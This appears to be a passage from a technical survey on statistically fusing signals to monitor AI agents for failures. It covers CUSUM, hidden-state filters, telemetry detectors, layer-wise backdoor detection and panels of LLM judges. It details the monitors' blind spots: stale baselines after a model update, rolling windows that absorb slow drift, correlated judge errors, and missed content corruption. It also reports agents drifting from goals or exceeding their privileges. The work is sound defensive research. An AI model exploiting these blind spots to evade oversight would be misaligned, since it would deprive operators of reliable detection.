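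Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay among all rules with the same average time to a false alarm, as Fellouris and Sokolov (2014) recount in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*. When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly $\ln\gamma / I$, where $\gamma$ is the average number of steps to a false alarm and $I$ is the average evidence per failing step. Here $I = 2$, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 1.2 steps to the delay.

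The proof assumes that readings are independent over time and that the designer knows their distribution before and after the change. Agent signals are often not independent, because a hard document makes several steps in a row look bad. If each healthy reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with each further step, the sum over a long stretch has about three times the variance of a sum of independent readings. The same threshold then produces many more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how each output depends on the past, rather than a change in the outputs alone.

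Healthy behaviour can also change during a conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that performance began to decline at the first turn, before a monitor could collect a reference period. In one replay, with false alarms limited to 5%, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes. In another test, which removed this background decline, the researchers developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM rule detected deliberate drift within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another measure detected drift in 11 of the 18 dialogues on Llama and 16 of the 18 on Gemma, but it raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift, respectively. The samples are small, but the results suggest that operators should recheck the thresholds whenever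 the underlying model changes.

### Adding the totals or taking the largest

With several signals, an operator can run a CUSUM on each and raise an alarm when the largest total passes a threshold. Dubey's agent monitor works this way, with one total for each group of signals. Mei (2010) proposed adding the totals instead, in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*. He proved that, for independent streams, the delay before an alarm on the sum is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are kept very rare, whichever combination of streams is affected.

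At practical false-alarm rates, the choice matters a great deal. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, simulated 100 independent streams, some of which rose by one standard deviation. They set every rule to average about 5,000 steps before a false alarm, which for 200-step runs would mean false alarms in about 4% of healthy runs. Their version of the maximum estimates the size of the rise, while Mei's sum assumes the correct size. The average delays, in steps, were:

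| Streams that changed | Maximum | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The first two columns follow the same pattern as the sum and the maximum did for finished runs. The mixture rule is Xie and Siegmund's own. It assumes that each stream changes with probability $p_0$, here 10%, and adds up

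$$\sum_i \ln\left(1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{\ell_i}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the evidence from stream $i$ since a common onset, and the rule tries every recent onset. A stream with little evidence adds almost nothing, so unaffected streams contribute less noise. The mixture was slower than the maximum only when a single stream changed.

An agent monitor is more likely to have five signals than 100. Fellouris and Sokolov simulated five sensors, two of which rose by one standard deviation. Each detector averaged 100,000 steps to a false alarm. A detector watching only those two sensors took 10.6 steps to detect the change. One that searched over all subsets took 13.4, and the sum of CUSUMs took 15.3. Not knowing which signals will respond therefore adds about three steps here, and using the simpler sum adds about two more.

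They also found that setting separate thresholds for the maximum can delay alarms. An operator might give stronger signals higher thresholds so that every signal takes equally long to raise an alarm, but then they all take as long as the weakest. If one signal rises by two standard deviations in a failure and another by one, evidence from the stronger signal accumulates four times as fast. When false alarms are very rare, equalising the delays would make the stronger signal take about four times as long as necessary to raise an alarm.

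### Signals that respond at different speeds

A failed tool call appears in the log immediately, while a judge model may flag the problem only after reading several more steps. A rule that combines readings from the same step can therefore miss the failure even when both signals respond clearly.

Suppose each failure raises two independent signals by two standard deviations for ten steps. One rule adds the two z-scores at each step and sets its threshold so that 1% of healthy 200-step runs trigger a false alarm. This rule catches 79% of failures when both signals rise during the same ten steps, but only 12% when the second rises after the first has returned to normal. A separate CUSUM on each signal, which keeps a running total of its deviations above normal, catches over 99% in both cases because either total can reach the alarm threshold alone.

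Short bursts are harder to detect. A three-step burst raises a signal's total to about 6, which is below the threshold, and the total falls back to zero about three steps after the burst ends. If the judge reads the run only every 20 steps, the tool log's total has probably returned to zero by the time the judge responds. Adding the totals helps only if the first is still high when the second rises.

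Xie and Siegmund note that Mei's sum of CUSUMs could be useful when signals respond at different times, because each CUSUM has its own onset time. Their mixture rule assumes the same onset time for all signals, which gives it an advantage when the signals do change together.

Some failures develop gradually. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, extended the mixture approach to machines that wear out, where an unknown subset of sensors starts to drift up or down at unknown rates. Their method detects a slope instead of a sudden step. An agent that slowly loses track of its task might produce similar signals, but using the method requires knowing each signal's mean and variance when the system is healthy.

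### Hidden-state filters

CUSUM gives a total and an alarm. A *hidden-state filter* gives a probability for each state at every step, which is what a composite state estimate is supposed to provide. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) uses such a filter to infer what a driver intends to do, and sets out its parts:

- a list of hidden states;
- an initial probability for each state;
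- a *transition model*, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another between steps;
- an *observation model*, which gives the probability of each reading in each state.

Let $b_{t-1}(s')$ be the probability of state $s'$ after the previous step, $P(s \mid s')$ the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$, and $G(x_t \mid s)$ the probability of the new reading in state $s$. The filter first predicts and then corrects:

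$$\tilde b_t(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s')\, b_{t-1}(s'), \qquad b_t(s) = \frac{G(x_t \mid s)\,\tilde b_t(s)}{\sum_j G(x_t \mid j)\,\tilde b_t(j)}$$

Suppose the invoice agent, when healthy, starts drifting with probability 2% per step. When drifting, it recovers with probability 10%, keeps drifting with probability 80% and starts failing with probability 10%. Once it is failing, it never recovers. The next tool call returns an error. Errors happen on 5% of steps when the agent is healthy, 20% when it is drifting and 50% when it is failing.

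| | Healthy | Drifting | Failing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the step | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| After prediction | 89.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| Probability of an error | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.0445 | 0.0164 | 0.0140 |
| After the error | 59% | 22% | 19% |

Each entry in the last row is a product divided by the sum of the products, 0.0749. With several signals, $G$ is their joint probability, so the filter requires the same information about how the signals depend on each other as the likelihood-ratio rule does.

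After this error, the filter gives a 41% chance that something is wrong but barely distinguishes drifting from failing. Deciding whether to raise an alarm is a different task from estimating the agent's condition. Reinhard and Zoubir (2026), in *(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation*, explain that using the best detector and then the best estimator does not necessarily give the best combined system. In their radar example, a strong but wide echo shows that a target is present without locating it precisely. A designer may have to accept slightly worse detection to get a better estimate.

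#### Unknown transition rates

The 2% chance of drifting at each step makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it is far too high for the running example. Over 200 steps, 98% of runs would leave the healthy state at least once. If only 20 of 100,000 runs fail and each has 200 steps, the chance is about one in a million per step.

The transition rate changes how much evidence the filter needs. A simpler filter might have only healthy and failing states, with the same error rates of 5% and 50%. If the agent starts healthy and the transition rate is 2%, two errors in a row raise the probability that it is failing to 70%. If the rate is one in a million, it takes six errors in a row to pass 50%.

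To estimate the transition rates, an operator needs to know when runs changed state, but most records have only one label for the whole run. The transition model also assumes that the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the agent has been in it. If a drifting agent has an 80% chance of continuing to drift at each step, the drift lasts five steps on average, and the agent is as likely to recover after fifty steps as after one.

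#### States without labels

Software can also learn the states from unlabelled sequences, but someone then has to work out what they mean. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) fitted a hidden-state model to sequences of right and wrong answers on benchmarks and found three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The paper describes these as statistical constructs with no predefined meaning, not as internal states of the LLM, so they don't necessarily correspond to healthy, drifting and failing. For example, a run of difficult questions could produce a low-success state without any change in the LLM.

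*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) instead proposes a *Kalman filter*, which estimates a continuous quantity. The filter treats an agent's health as unobservable and estimates how far that health has degraded and how fast it is degrading, mainly from one total score. It produces a smooth health curve with a margin of error. In the standard linear Kalman filter, that margin depends on the noise levels the engineer assumes and not on the readings, so a narrow margin doesn't show that the score measures health.

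#### Old evidence counted as new

The formula for $G(x_t \mid s)$ treats each reading as independent of earlier ones once the state is fixed. If the invoice agent gets three errors in a row, the example filter raises the probability of failing from 2% to 87%. But suppose the first error came from a database outage, and the other two came from retrying the same query during it. The retries would have failed in any state, so they add no information. The correct probability after all three steps is about 23%.

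A judge model that rereads the whole transcript at every step creates the same problem. It may react to one suspicious sentence fifty times, and the filter then multiplies in that evidence each time. If several signals also share errors within each step, the overconfidence grows faster. Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the judge only new material, or by adding a state such as "database down" that explains the repeated errors, but they have to anticipate the cause.

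### A language model as the source of evidence

The observation model is especially hard to write when the evidence includes emails, documents and tool outputs. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, gives this job to a language model. At each step, the model reads the evidence and returns a probability $q_t(s)$ for every state. The filter then multiplies its own prediction for each state by a power of that probability, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

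$$b_t(s) \;\propto\; \tilde b_t(s) \times q_t(s)^{\eta}$$

The exponent $\eta$, between 0 and 1, limits the language model's influence. The filter ignores the model at 0 and uses its probabilities in full at 1.

Dixon proves that this update is the unique best compromise between the predicted probabilities and the language model's answer, under a particular measure of distance. The proof doesn't show that the output matches how often each state occurs.

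A more basic difficulty is that Bayes' rule uses the probability of the evidence given each state, while $q_t$ is the probability of each state given the evidence. The two are proportional only if the language model's estimate starts from equal probabilities for all states. If $q_t$ already reflects how rare failures are, the filter counts that rarity twice, once through $q_t$ and once through its own prior.

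The error from the worked example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the language model gives exactly the right answer after the error, 59% healthy, 22% drifting and 19% failing. With $\eta = 1$, the filter multiplies these by its own predictions and reports 96% healthy and 1% failing. The error should have raised the probability of failing from 2.8% to 19%, but the update lowers it. With an exponent of 0.5, the probability still falls, but only to 1.6%. The correct fix is to divide $q_t$ by the probabilities the language model started from, which the operator would have to specify or estimate.

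The exponent helps with repeated evidence, but only roughly. Suppose the judge gives the same reading three times, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1,000, while using $\eta = 0.5$ gives about 32. The correct ratio is 10 if the repetitions contain nothing new and 1,000 if they are independent, so no single exponent suits both cases.

Dixon claims only that the filtering step is Bayesian given the chosen states, transition rates, exponent and treatment of the evidence. A fully Bayesian version would also represent uncertainty about the transition rates and the exponent. Even the narrower claim requires $q_t^\eta$ to work as a likelihood, which nobody has shown for a language model's answers.

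The test used stock-market data from 2021 to 2025, not agent runs. The four states were risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis, and neutral was the most probable state 84% of the time. The paper recommends checking calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, but its results tables don't include one. They also don't include values for $\eta$ or the transition rates.

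The paper's risk measure multiplies the uncertainty of the state probabilities by a term for how much they have just changed and by the size of recent market losses. It could be useful for finding uncertain moments, but it would be a poor alarm for failing agents. If the other two factors are equal, a filter that is 98% sure of failure scores less than an eighth as high as one that reports the 59%, 22% and 19% above.

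A companion paper, *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026), does report calibration. In it, a language model estimated the probabilities of five economic states directly, with its previous estimate included in the prompt. Over 18 monthly decisions, it gave "Crisis" an average probability of 55%, but Crisis made up 33% of the reference labels. Those labels came from later market returns because nobody can observe the true state. Dixon suggests that the Crisis state absorbed several kinds of uncertainty, and warns that better calibration can't fix a badly chosen list of states.

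The average estimate for "Inflation Shock" was much closer to the observed frequency, at 16.5% against 16.7%, but its Brier score of 0.142 was slightly worse than the 0.139 that a constant forecast of 16.7% would have scored. For all five states, a constant forecast equal to the observed frequency would have beaten the language model, although a forecaster would know that frequency only afterwards. Portfolios based on the model's estimates still had the best risk-adjusted returns of the six strategies compared, so good results from acting on a state estimate don't show that its probabilities are right.

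## Experiments that fuse telemetry from agent runs

Dixon's tests of a state estimate used market data. Dubey instead fused telemetry, the stream of measurements a running system produces, from 2,823 runs of AI agents. The runs cover 25 datasets, three software frameworks and four language models. Most of the failing runs contain an *injected* failure, which the experimenter caused on purpose. The preprint gives the number of runs that used real tools as 770 in one passage and as all 2,823 in another.

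### Two detectors and the failures they share

Dubey's main comparison involves two detectors trained only on healthy runs. Both use the 43 numbers per step described earlier, which cover text, token uncertainty and actions.

The first detector is an *echo-state network*, a neural network with memory and fixed random internal connections. Training adjusts only its output layer, which predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. A step is surprising if it is far from the prediction. A separate CUSUM for each group of signals adds up the surprise, and the detector uses the largest total. The second detector computes a Mahalanobis distance from healthy behaviour at each step, without accumulating evidence from earlier steps.

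On simulated telemetry, the three separate totals mattered more than the choice of network. When Dubey gave a conventionally trained network the same totals, it overtook the echo-state network. Removing the token-uncertainty signal in four datasets left the echo-state network's AUROC unchanged to three decimal places.

In 1,002 runs with injected failures, the two detectors raised alarms as follows:

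| | Mahalanobis alarm | No Mahalanobis alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Echo-state alarm | 372 | 273 | 645 |
| No echo-state alarm | 57 | 300 | 357 |
| Total | 429 | 573 | 1,002 |

About a third of the failures (330) were caught by one detector but not the other, so fusion could catch more than either detector alone. But both detectors missed 300 failures, more than the roughly 204 expected if their misses were independent. Pooling easy and hard failures is enough to cause this overlap.

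*ReAP* (2026) found a similar imbalance between two monitors for robots, one that predicts trouble and one that recognises visible failures. In one test, the first caught 17 failed runs that the second missed, and the second caught 4 that the first missed. Requiring both alarms would miss all 21 of these runs, while accepting either would catch them but raise more false alarms.

Which of Dubey's detectors is better depends on how long a run continues after the failure begins. The echo-state network's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the Mahalanobis detector's when the run continued for three steps or fewer, and 40 points higher when it continued for nine or more, which gave the network time to accumulate evidence. On two datasets of short runs, the Mahalanobis detector ranked runs better, with AUROCs of 0.848 against 0.777 and 0.665 against 0.556.

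### The fused score against the better detector

Dubey combined the two scores with logistic regression, fitting the weights on some labelled runs and testing them on others. The Mahalanobis detector's share of the total weight ranged from 38% where runs continued long after the onset to 99% where they ended soon after it.

Averaged over eight datasets, the fused score had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.802 for the echo-state network and 0.807 for the Mahalanobis detector. But on seven of the eight datasets, the fused score did not beat the better of the two detectors. Picking the better detector for each dataset would have given an average of about 0.840, which is 0.014 higher than the fused score's average.

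These results are compatible because each detector did badly on some dataset and the fused score did not do badly on any. Suppose one detector scores 0.90 and 0.60 on two datasets and the other scores 0.60 and 0.90. Both average 0.75. A fused score of 0.85 on each dataset has a higher average, but is below the better detector's 0.90 on both.

Fusion did less well on detection rate, where it fell short of the better detector on all eight datasets, by 14 percentage points on average. It caught all 372 failures that both detectors had caught, 66% of those that only the echo-state network had caught, 79% of those that only the Mahalanobis detector had caught, and 1% of the rest. In all, it caught about 600 failures, fewer than the echo-state network's total of 645. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it can rise while detection at a strict threshold falls.

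Dubey recommends the fused score as a default when the operator doesn't know what kind of deployment to expect. That is reasonable, but fitting the weights requires labelled failures. An operator who has labelled failures from a deployment could also use them to pick the better detector. Without them, the operator must use weights fitted on other data, and the best weights varied enormously between datasets.

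### An equal vote for a useless detector

Dubey's test on ATBench, a collection of agent runs that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe, shows the danger of borrowed weights. On 604 of these runs, the echo-state network had an AUROC of 0.779, while the Mahalanobis detector was at chance, with 0.457. Every fusion that gave them equal weight scored between 0.438 and 0.463, about the same as the Mahalanobis detector alone.

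This result is worse than dilution alone would explain. For two independent, bell-shaped scores with the same spread, the formulas from earlier sections predict an AUROC of about 0.68 for the sum. Even perfect correlation would lower it only to about 0.63. The Mahalanobis score probably dominated the sum. Dubey puts both scores on a common scale before adding them, but a score with occasional extreme values can still outweigh one without them.

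Equal weighting would have looked harmless to an operator without labels, since healthy runs alone can't show which detector responds to failures.

The echo-state network caught 51% of the unsafe runs in ATBench in which the agent took actions beyond its privileges, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

### Separate and shared false-alarm budgets

On Dubey's own data too, the monitor was poor at detecting failures that change content without changing behaviour. It caught at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document, so Dubey added nine signals about content, such as whether a search result resembles the query and whether structured data begins in a valid format.

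There were several ways to add them. The content signals could have their own threshold, so that either they or the original monitor could raise the alarm. They could share one false-alarm budget with the original signals. Or a logistic regression could learn the weights from labelled failures. On 874 injected failures from ten datasets, detection rates changed as follows:

| Method of adding content signals | Corrupted content | Behavioural failures |
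|---|---:|---:|
| Own threshold | 27% → 58% | 74% → 79% |
| Shared budget | 27% → 45% | 74% → 73% |
| Logistic regression | 21% → 32% | 71% → 69% |

When signals share a budget, the common threshold has to rise as new ones are added, so some failures that were previously detected are missed. With their own threshold, the content signals added 123 detections and lost none.

That comparison favours the separate threshold, though, because adding a threshold can only add alarms and so can never lose a detection. By the union bound, the resulting false-alarm rate can be as high as the two false-alarm budgets combined. A fair test would give both methods the same total rate of false alarms.

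Logistic regression was the only method that used labels, and it gained the least. Among behavioural failures, it gained 23 detections and lost 32. Labels help only if the fitted rule works well at the threshold the operator will use, and logistic regression optimises fit across all runs rather than detection at a low false-alarm rate.

### Error rates that did not carry over

Dubey also tried fusion in sequence, with a lightweight monitor choosing which steps to send to a judge model. In simulation, this scheme made 82% of the detections that judging every step would have made, with 8% of the judge calls. The simulation assumed a judge that catches 90% of failures and falsely flags 2% of healthy cases. Dubey measured the real judge's rates at 55% and 5%. With those rates, the scheme still avoided most of the judge calls but recovered only 43% of the detections.

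One likely reason is that repeated checks compensate for a weak judge. If its misses were independent from step to step, a judge that catches 55% of failures in one check would catch 98% in five. A scheme that calls the judge sparingly loses those extra chances, but it would lose much less with a judge that catches 90% in one check.

The healthy baseline was even more fragile. Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent running Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to one running Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. AUROC was 0.527, barely above chance, and 75% of healthy runs raised an alarm. In the service with 100,000 runs a day, that would be about 75,000 false alarms. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised AUROC to 0.885, so the monitor could detect the failures when its baseline came from the same model.

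Changing the threshold alone could not have fixed this, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The monitor had to be refitted on healthy runs from the new model. Refitting takes 1.7 seconds, but the operator first has to collect those runs and make sure that they are healthy. The monitor is therefore least reliable just after a model update.

The echo-state network still ranked runs usefully on AFTraj-2K, another outside collection, with an AUROC of 0.745 across 1,882 runs. The best fused score was slightly higher, at 0.760. But the alarm threshold didn't carry over. With false alarms limited to 5%, the network caught only 4.8% of the failures, about what random alarms would catch. 61% of the failing runs ended within three steps of the onset, which left CUSUM almost no time to accumulate evidence.

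### Failures that nobody injected

Dubey collected 30 runs without interference, using a setting that makes a model's wording more random. Eleven failed. In seven of these the agent stopped before finishing, in three it made up a count, and in one it blended retrieved material into an unsupported answer.

The monitors caught one of the three invented counts. They ranked the failing runs at or below the healthy ones, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42. With so few runs, chance could produce values like these, so they don't show that the monitors tend to rank failing runs as healthier. They also don't support the much better results on injected failures. Even when the healthy baseline came from runs with the same randomness setting, 36% of healthy runs triggered an alarm.

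A larger follow-up of 55 runs was inconclusive because it contained only two invented facts. Dubey had committed in advance to making no claim with fewer than ten.

Simple checks did better on these failures. A five-line program that checks whether the last step is empty or an unfinished tool call caught all seven runs that had stopped early, with no false alarms. Dubey then built *deterministic checks*, which apply a fixed rule instead of a statistical threshold. One recomputes the agent's total from the tool results it received. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. For the invoice agent, these would recompute the overcharges and verify that the agent had looked up all forty invoices.

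On the same runs, with the usual randomness setting, the checks and the behavioural monitor compared as follows:

| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Behavioural monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures from these runs, so the catch rates are somewhat optimistic. On 120 new runs with the checks unchanged, recomputing the totals caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

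Zero false alarms in 63 runs is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, or about 5,000 false alarms a day in the running example. The stronger reason to expect a low rate is that a false alarm requires a mistake in the check or a task that the check doesn't fit, not just an unusual run. The same design limits the checks to tasks where someone can state in advance what the agent must calculate and which tools it must call. The checks will also miss wrong but plausible figures if the agent adds them correctly.

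A composite score would not have shown which check failed, and that information was useful for fixing wrong runs. Dubey restarted 55 wrong runs from an earlier step. A plain retry fixed 16% of them, a general request to check the work fixed 36%, and a retry that named the failed check fixed 45%. Naming the check may therefore account for only part of the gain over a plain retry.

### Rolling baselines in a five-score monitor

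Shukla's monitor updates its baselines continuously to keep them from going stale. It converts each metric into a rolling z-score, which compares the latest reading with the average and spread of a recent window (80 readings by default). It then combines these z-scores into the five scores described earlier. It raises an alarm if one score departs from its own moving average, or if the five together are too far from their usual pattern.

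Shukla simulated agents that drift from their goal and compared the combined monitor with each of its parts:

| Method | Average delay | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed limits on each metric | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Joint distance only | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
| Combined monitor | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

The combined monitor raises an alarm when either test does, which explains its shorter delay but not its lower false-alarm rate. If it used the same thresholds as its parts, it would raise every false alarm that either part raises, so its rate would be at least 3.1%. Stricter thresholds could lower the rate, but they would normally lengthen the delay, and Shukla doesn't explain how both improved. The time saved against moving averages is also given in the text as 1.6 to 3.3 seconds across failure types, while the table implies 4.2 seconds for goal drift.

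Shukla also describes two weeks of logs from a working office assistant. The logs contain 8,400 events, and the two people who labelled the anomalies mostly agreed. The paper gives no separate detection or false-alarm rates for these logs, though they could have been the most informative part of the study.

Rolling z-scores have a further weakness when the aim is to detect drift. Suppose a metric rises by $b$ at every reading for a whole window of $w$ readings. The latest value is then about $bw/2$ above the window's average. The rise also inflates the window's standard deviation to at least $bw/\sqrt{12}$, so the average z-score can't exceed

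$$\frac{bw/2}{bw/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$$

however steep the rise is. A steep rise can trigger an alarm soon after it begins, while most of the window is still healthy. A slow one may never do so.

Sudden failures also become harder to detect over time. If a metric jumps by four standard deviations and stays there, its typical z-score falls to about 0.9 when the new level fills half the window, and to zero when it fills the whole window, because the baseline then contains only the failing agent's behaviour. Dubey's fixed baseline becomes outdated when the model changes, while Shukla's moving baseline gradually absorbs the failure. An operator could keep both, but would then have to decide how to interpret disagreements between them.

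### One layer or all of them

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers. Min and colleagues' monitor takes anomaly scores from all the layers and combines them using a Mahalanobis distance. Each score measures how far the change in activations from one layer to the next is from its usual value in clean examples.

They tested the monitor on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a tampered model shows when a prompt contains a certain trigger. For comparison, they ran the same kind of detector on only one layer, the third from the end. Averages over 14 combinations of attack and task for each model were:

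| Model | Attacks missed, one layer | Attacks missed, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, fusion prevented some severe failures. In one combination, the single layer missed 70% of the triggers and the fused score missed none. The traces of these backdoors appeared mostly in earlier layers. On Gemma-2 they appeared near the end, which the single layer already covered, so the other layers added only noise. The fused score also had more false alarms on every model, which makes its advantage on Qwen2.5-14B hard to assess.

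On Llama-3, the single layer did far better than the fused score against some attacks and far worse against others, which the averages don't show. The single layer missed 0.5% of one attack, where the fused score missed 30%, and 41.5% of another, where the fused score missed 5.5%. An operator who knew the attack could choose the right layer, but without that knowledge the fused score is safer, for much the same reason that Dubey's fused score had the best average.

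Min and colleagues found that different threats tend to disturb different layers of a model. Prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules disturbed the early layers most, while instructions hidden in documents mostly disturbed the middle ones. This is a good reason to monitor all layers when the threat is unknown.

The score covers only part of what an operator would mean by an agent's state. The monitor runs once, after the model reads the prompt and before it writes anything, so the tests don't show how the score would behave over the steps of an agent's run. The score also barely detects factual mistakes. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, it separated wrong answers from right ones with AUROCs of only 0.475 to 0.580. The variance of layer scores was 1.5 to 1.7 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, but a distance from the average isn't designed to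 detect a difference in variance.

### Role, goal and evidence

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, define the state they want to estimate before choosing signals for it. Their monitor checks whether a run is still carrying out the task the user authorised. It estimates three kinds of departure from that task, each on a scale from 0 to 1: role (actions outside the agent's remit), goal (pursuit of a different objective) and evidence (claims or actions unsupported by what the agent has seen).

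A language model describes each step by choosing from fixed categories, such as "mildly unusual" for how well an action fits the role. Fixed rules turn these choices into the three departures $r_t$, $g_t$ and $e_t$, and then into a running total:

$$u_t = 0.34\,r_t + 0.33\,g_t + 0.33\,e_t + 0.25\,\phi_t, \qquad s_t = 0.85\,s_{t-1} + u_t$$

The extra term $\phi_t$ is zero unless all three departures exceed 0.4, so simultaneous problems count for more. An alarm is triggered if $u_t$ exceeds 0.75 or $s_t$ exceeds 0.65, and some step-level labels can also trigger one. The limit on $u_t$ is redundant because $s_t$ is never smaller than $u_t$ and has the lower limit.

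The running total also makes the monitor sensitive to the length of the run. If every step has a mild departure of $u_t = 0.12$, the total stays below 0.65 for ten steps and passes it at the eleventh, so the monitor classifies the same behaviour as failing only because the run is longer.

He and colleagues tested every combination of the three departures on desktop computer tasks, using 24 healthy runs and 24 in which the agent drifted. They report the *F1 score*, which combines detection and precision in one number:

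$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{failures caught}}{\text{failures caught} + \text{all failures} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The published scores and false-alarm rates imply the following counts:

| Signals | Drift F1 | Caught, of 24 | False alarms, of 24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Role | 89.4% | 21 | 2 |
| Goal | 91.3% | 21 | 1 |
| Evidence | 57.1% | 10 | 1 |
| Role and goal | 91.7% | 22 | 2 |
| Role and evidence | 91.7% | 22 | 2 |
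| Goal and evidence | 88.9% | 20 | 1 |
| All three | 95.8% | 23 | 1 |

Adding the evidence signal to the goal signal lowered F1 from 91.3% to 88.9%, but adding both role and evidence raised it to 95.8%. An engineer who added signals one at a time and kept only those that raised F1 could have rejected evidence and missed the best combination.

However, these differences could easily be chance, because the drop is one run and the rise from goal alone to all three signals is two. The desktop tasks also contained no evidence-type drift, so the test does little to show what the evidence signal adds when that drift occurs.

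One false alarm in 24 healthy runs is a rate of 4.2%, with a plausible range up to about 21%. At 4.2%, the service in the running example would have about 4,200 false alarms and 19 caught failures a day, a precision of about 0.5%. The F1 score looks high because half of the test runs were failing.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 216 runs, combining all three departures gave the best AUROC with each of the three scoring language models. The gain over the best single departure ranged from 0.5 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini to 5.4 with Llama-3-8B. With Llama-3-8B, adding goal to evidence again lowered AUROC slightly, from 90.3% to 89.7%.

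He and colleagues contrast these results, all above 97%, with nine measures of single steps, the best of which reached 73.5%. The scores aren't comparable, because for single steps they labelled every step of a drifting run as positive, even those before the drift began, which match the steps of a healthy partner run. If half the steps come before the drift, even a perfect detector of bad steps would score only 75%.

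The monitor had more trouble with runs that only looked like progress, in which the agent left part of the task unfinished or kept working after it was done. Across three sets of tasks and three language models, F1 for these runs ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. Results were best on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when a task is complete. In financial and clinical questions the agent mostly reads, and the record of the run doesn't show whether it is checking carefully or repeating itself pointlessly, so reweighting role, goal and evidence can't separate the two.

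### What injected failures can and cannot show

Injecting failures lets experimenters measure some things that would otherwise take years to measure. They know the step at which an injected failure began, so they can measure the delay before an alarm. They can also isolate the signals' response to the failure by comparing the failing run with a healthy one that matches it up to that step. Injection also produces enough failures to estimate how often two detectors miss the same one. Dubey's table of 1,002 runs allows such an estimate.

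Negative results are the easiest to generalise. A monitor that can't detect a crude, deliberate corruption will probably miss a subtle accidental one.

Detection rates are much harder to carry over, because the experimenter chooses the mix of failures. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of loops and 10% of wrong documents. It would catch 45% of failures in a test with equal numbers of each, but only 17% in a service where nine failures in ten involve wrong documents. Ten of the eleven natural failures that Dubey collected were early stops or invented counts, which the injected failures didn't include. Fusion weights fitted to injected failures have the same bias, as in the earlier example of tool crashes.

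The test can also resemble the monitor too closely. He and colleagues created drift by giving the agent five types of instruction, each targeting role, goal or evidence, the three things the monitor scores. Their results therefore show that the monitor can detect the kinds of drift it was built to detect. Dubey's simulator writes the signs of failure directly into the telemetry, and Dubey makes no claim about deployment based on it.

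Labels can follow patterns that have little to do with failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that failing runs tend to be longer, and that the step labelled as decisive is usually the last. A rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without using the run's content. On failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance. They recommend reporting how far a method improves on such a rule.

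A fused monitor is especially prone to this problem because almost any running total or maximum grows with the length of a run. The early stops in Dubey's natural failures would then tend to get low scores, which may be why the monitors ranked those runs so poorly. Comparing the monitor with a rule that only counts steps would show how much of its performance comes from run length. Min and colleagues ran a related check on hidden instructions, where longer insertions could have raised scores simply by adding text. Longer insertions instead raised the score less.

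## Experiments with panels of language-model monitors

The detectors in Dubey's experiments used only a run's telemetry. A *panel* gives the same record of a run to several language models and combines their ratings. Models are easy to add, and the panel can keep working if one of them goes wrong. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they make their mistakes on different runs.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

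Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another in 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The judges were wrong on 28–36% of the items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula for correlated signals, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

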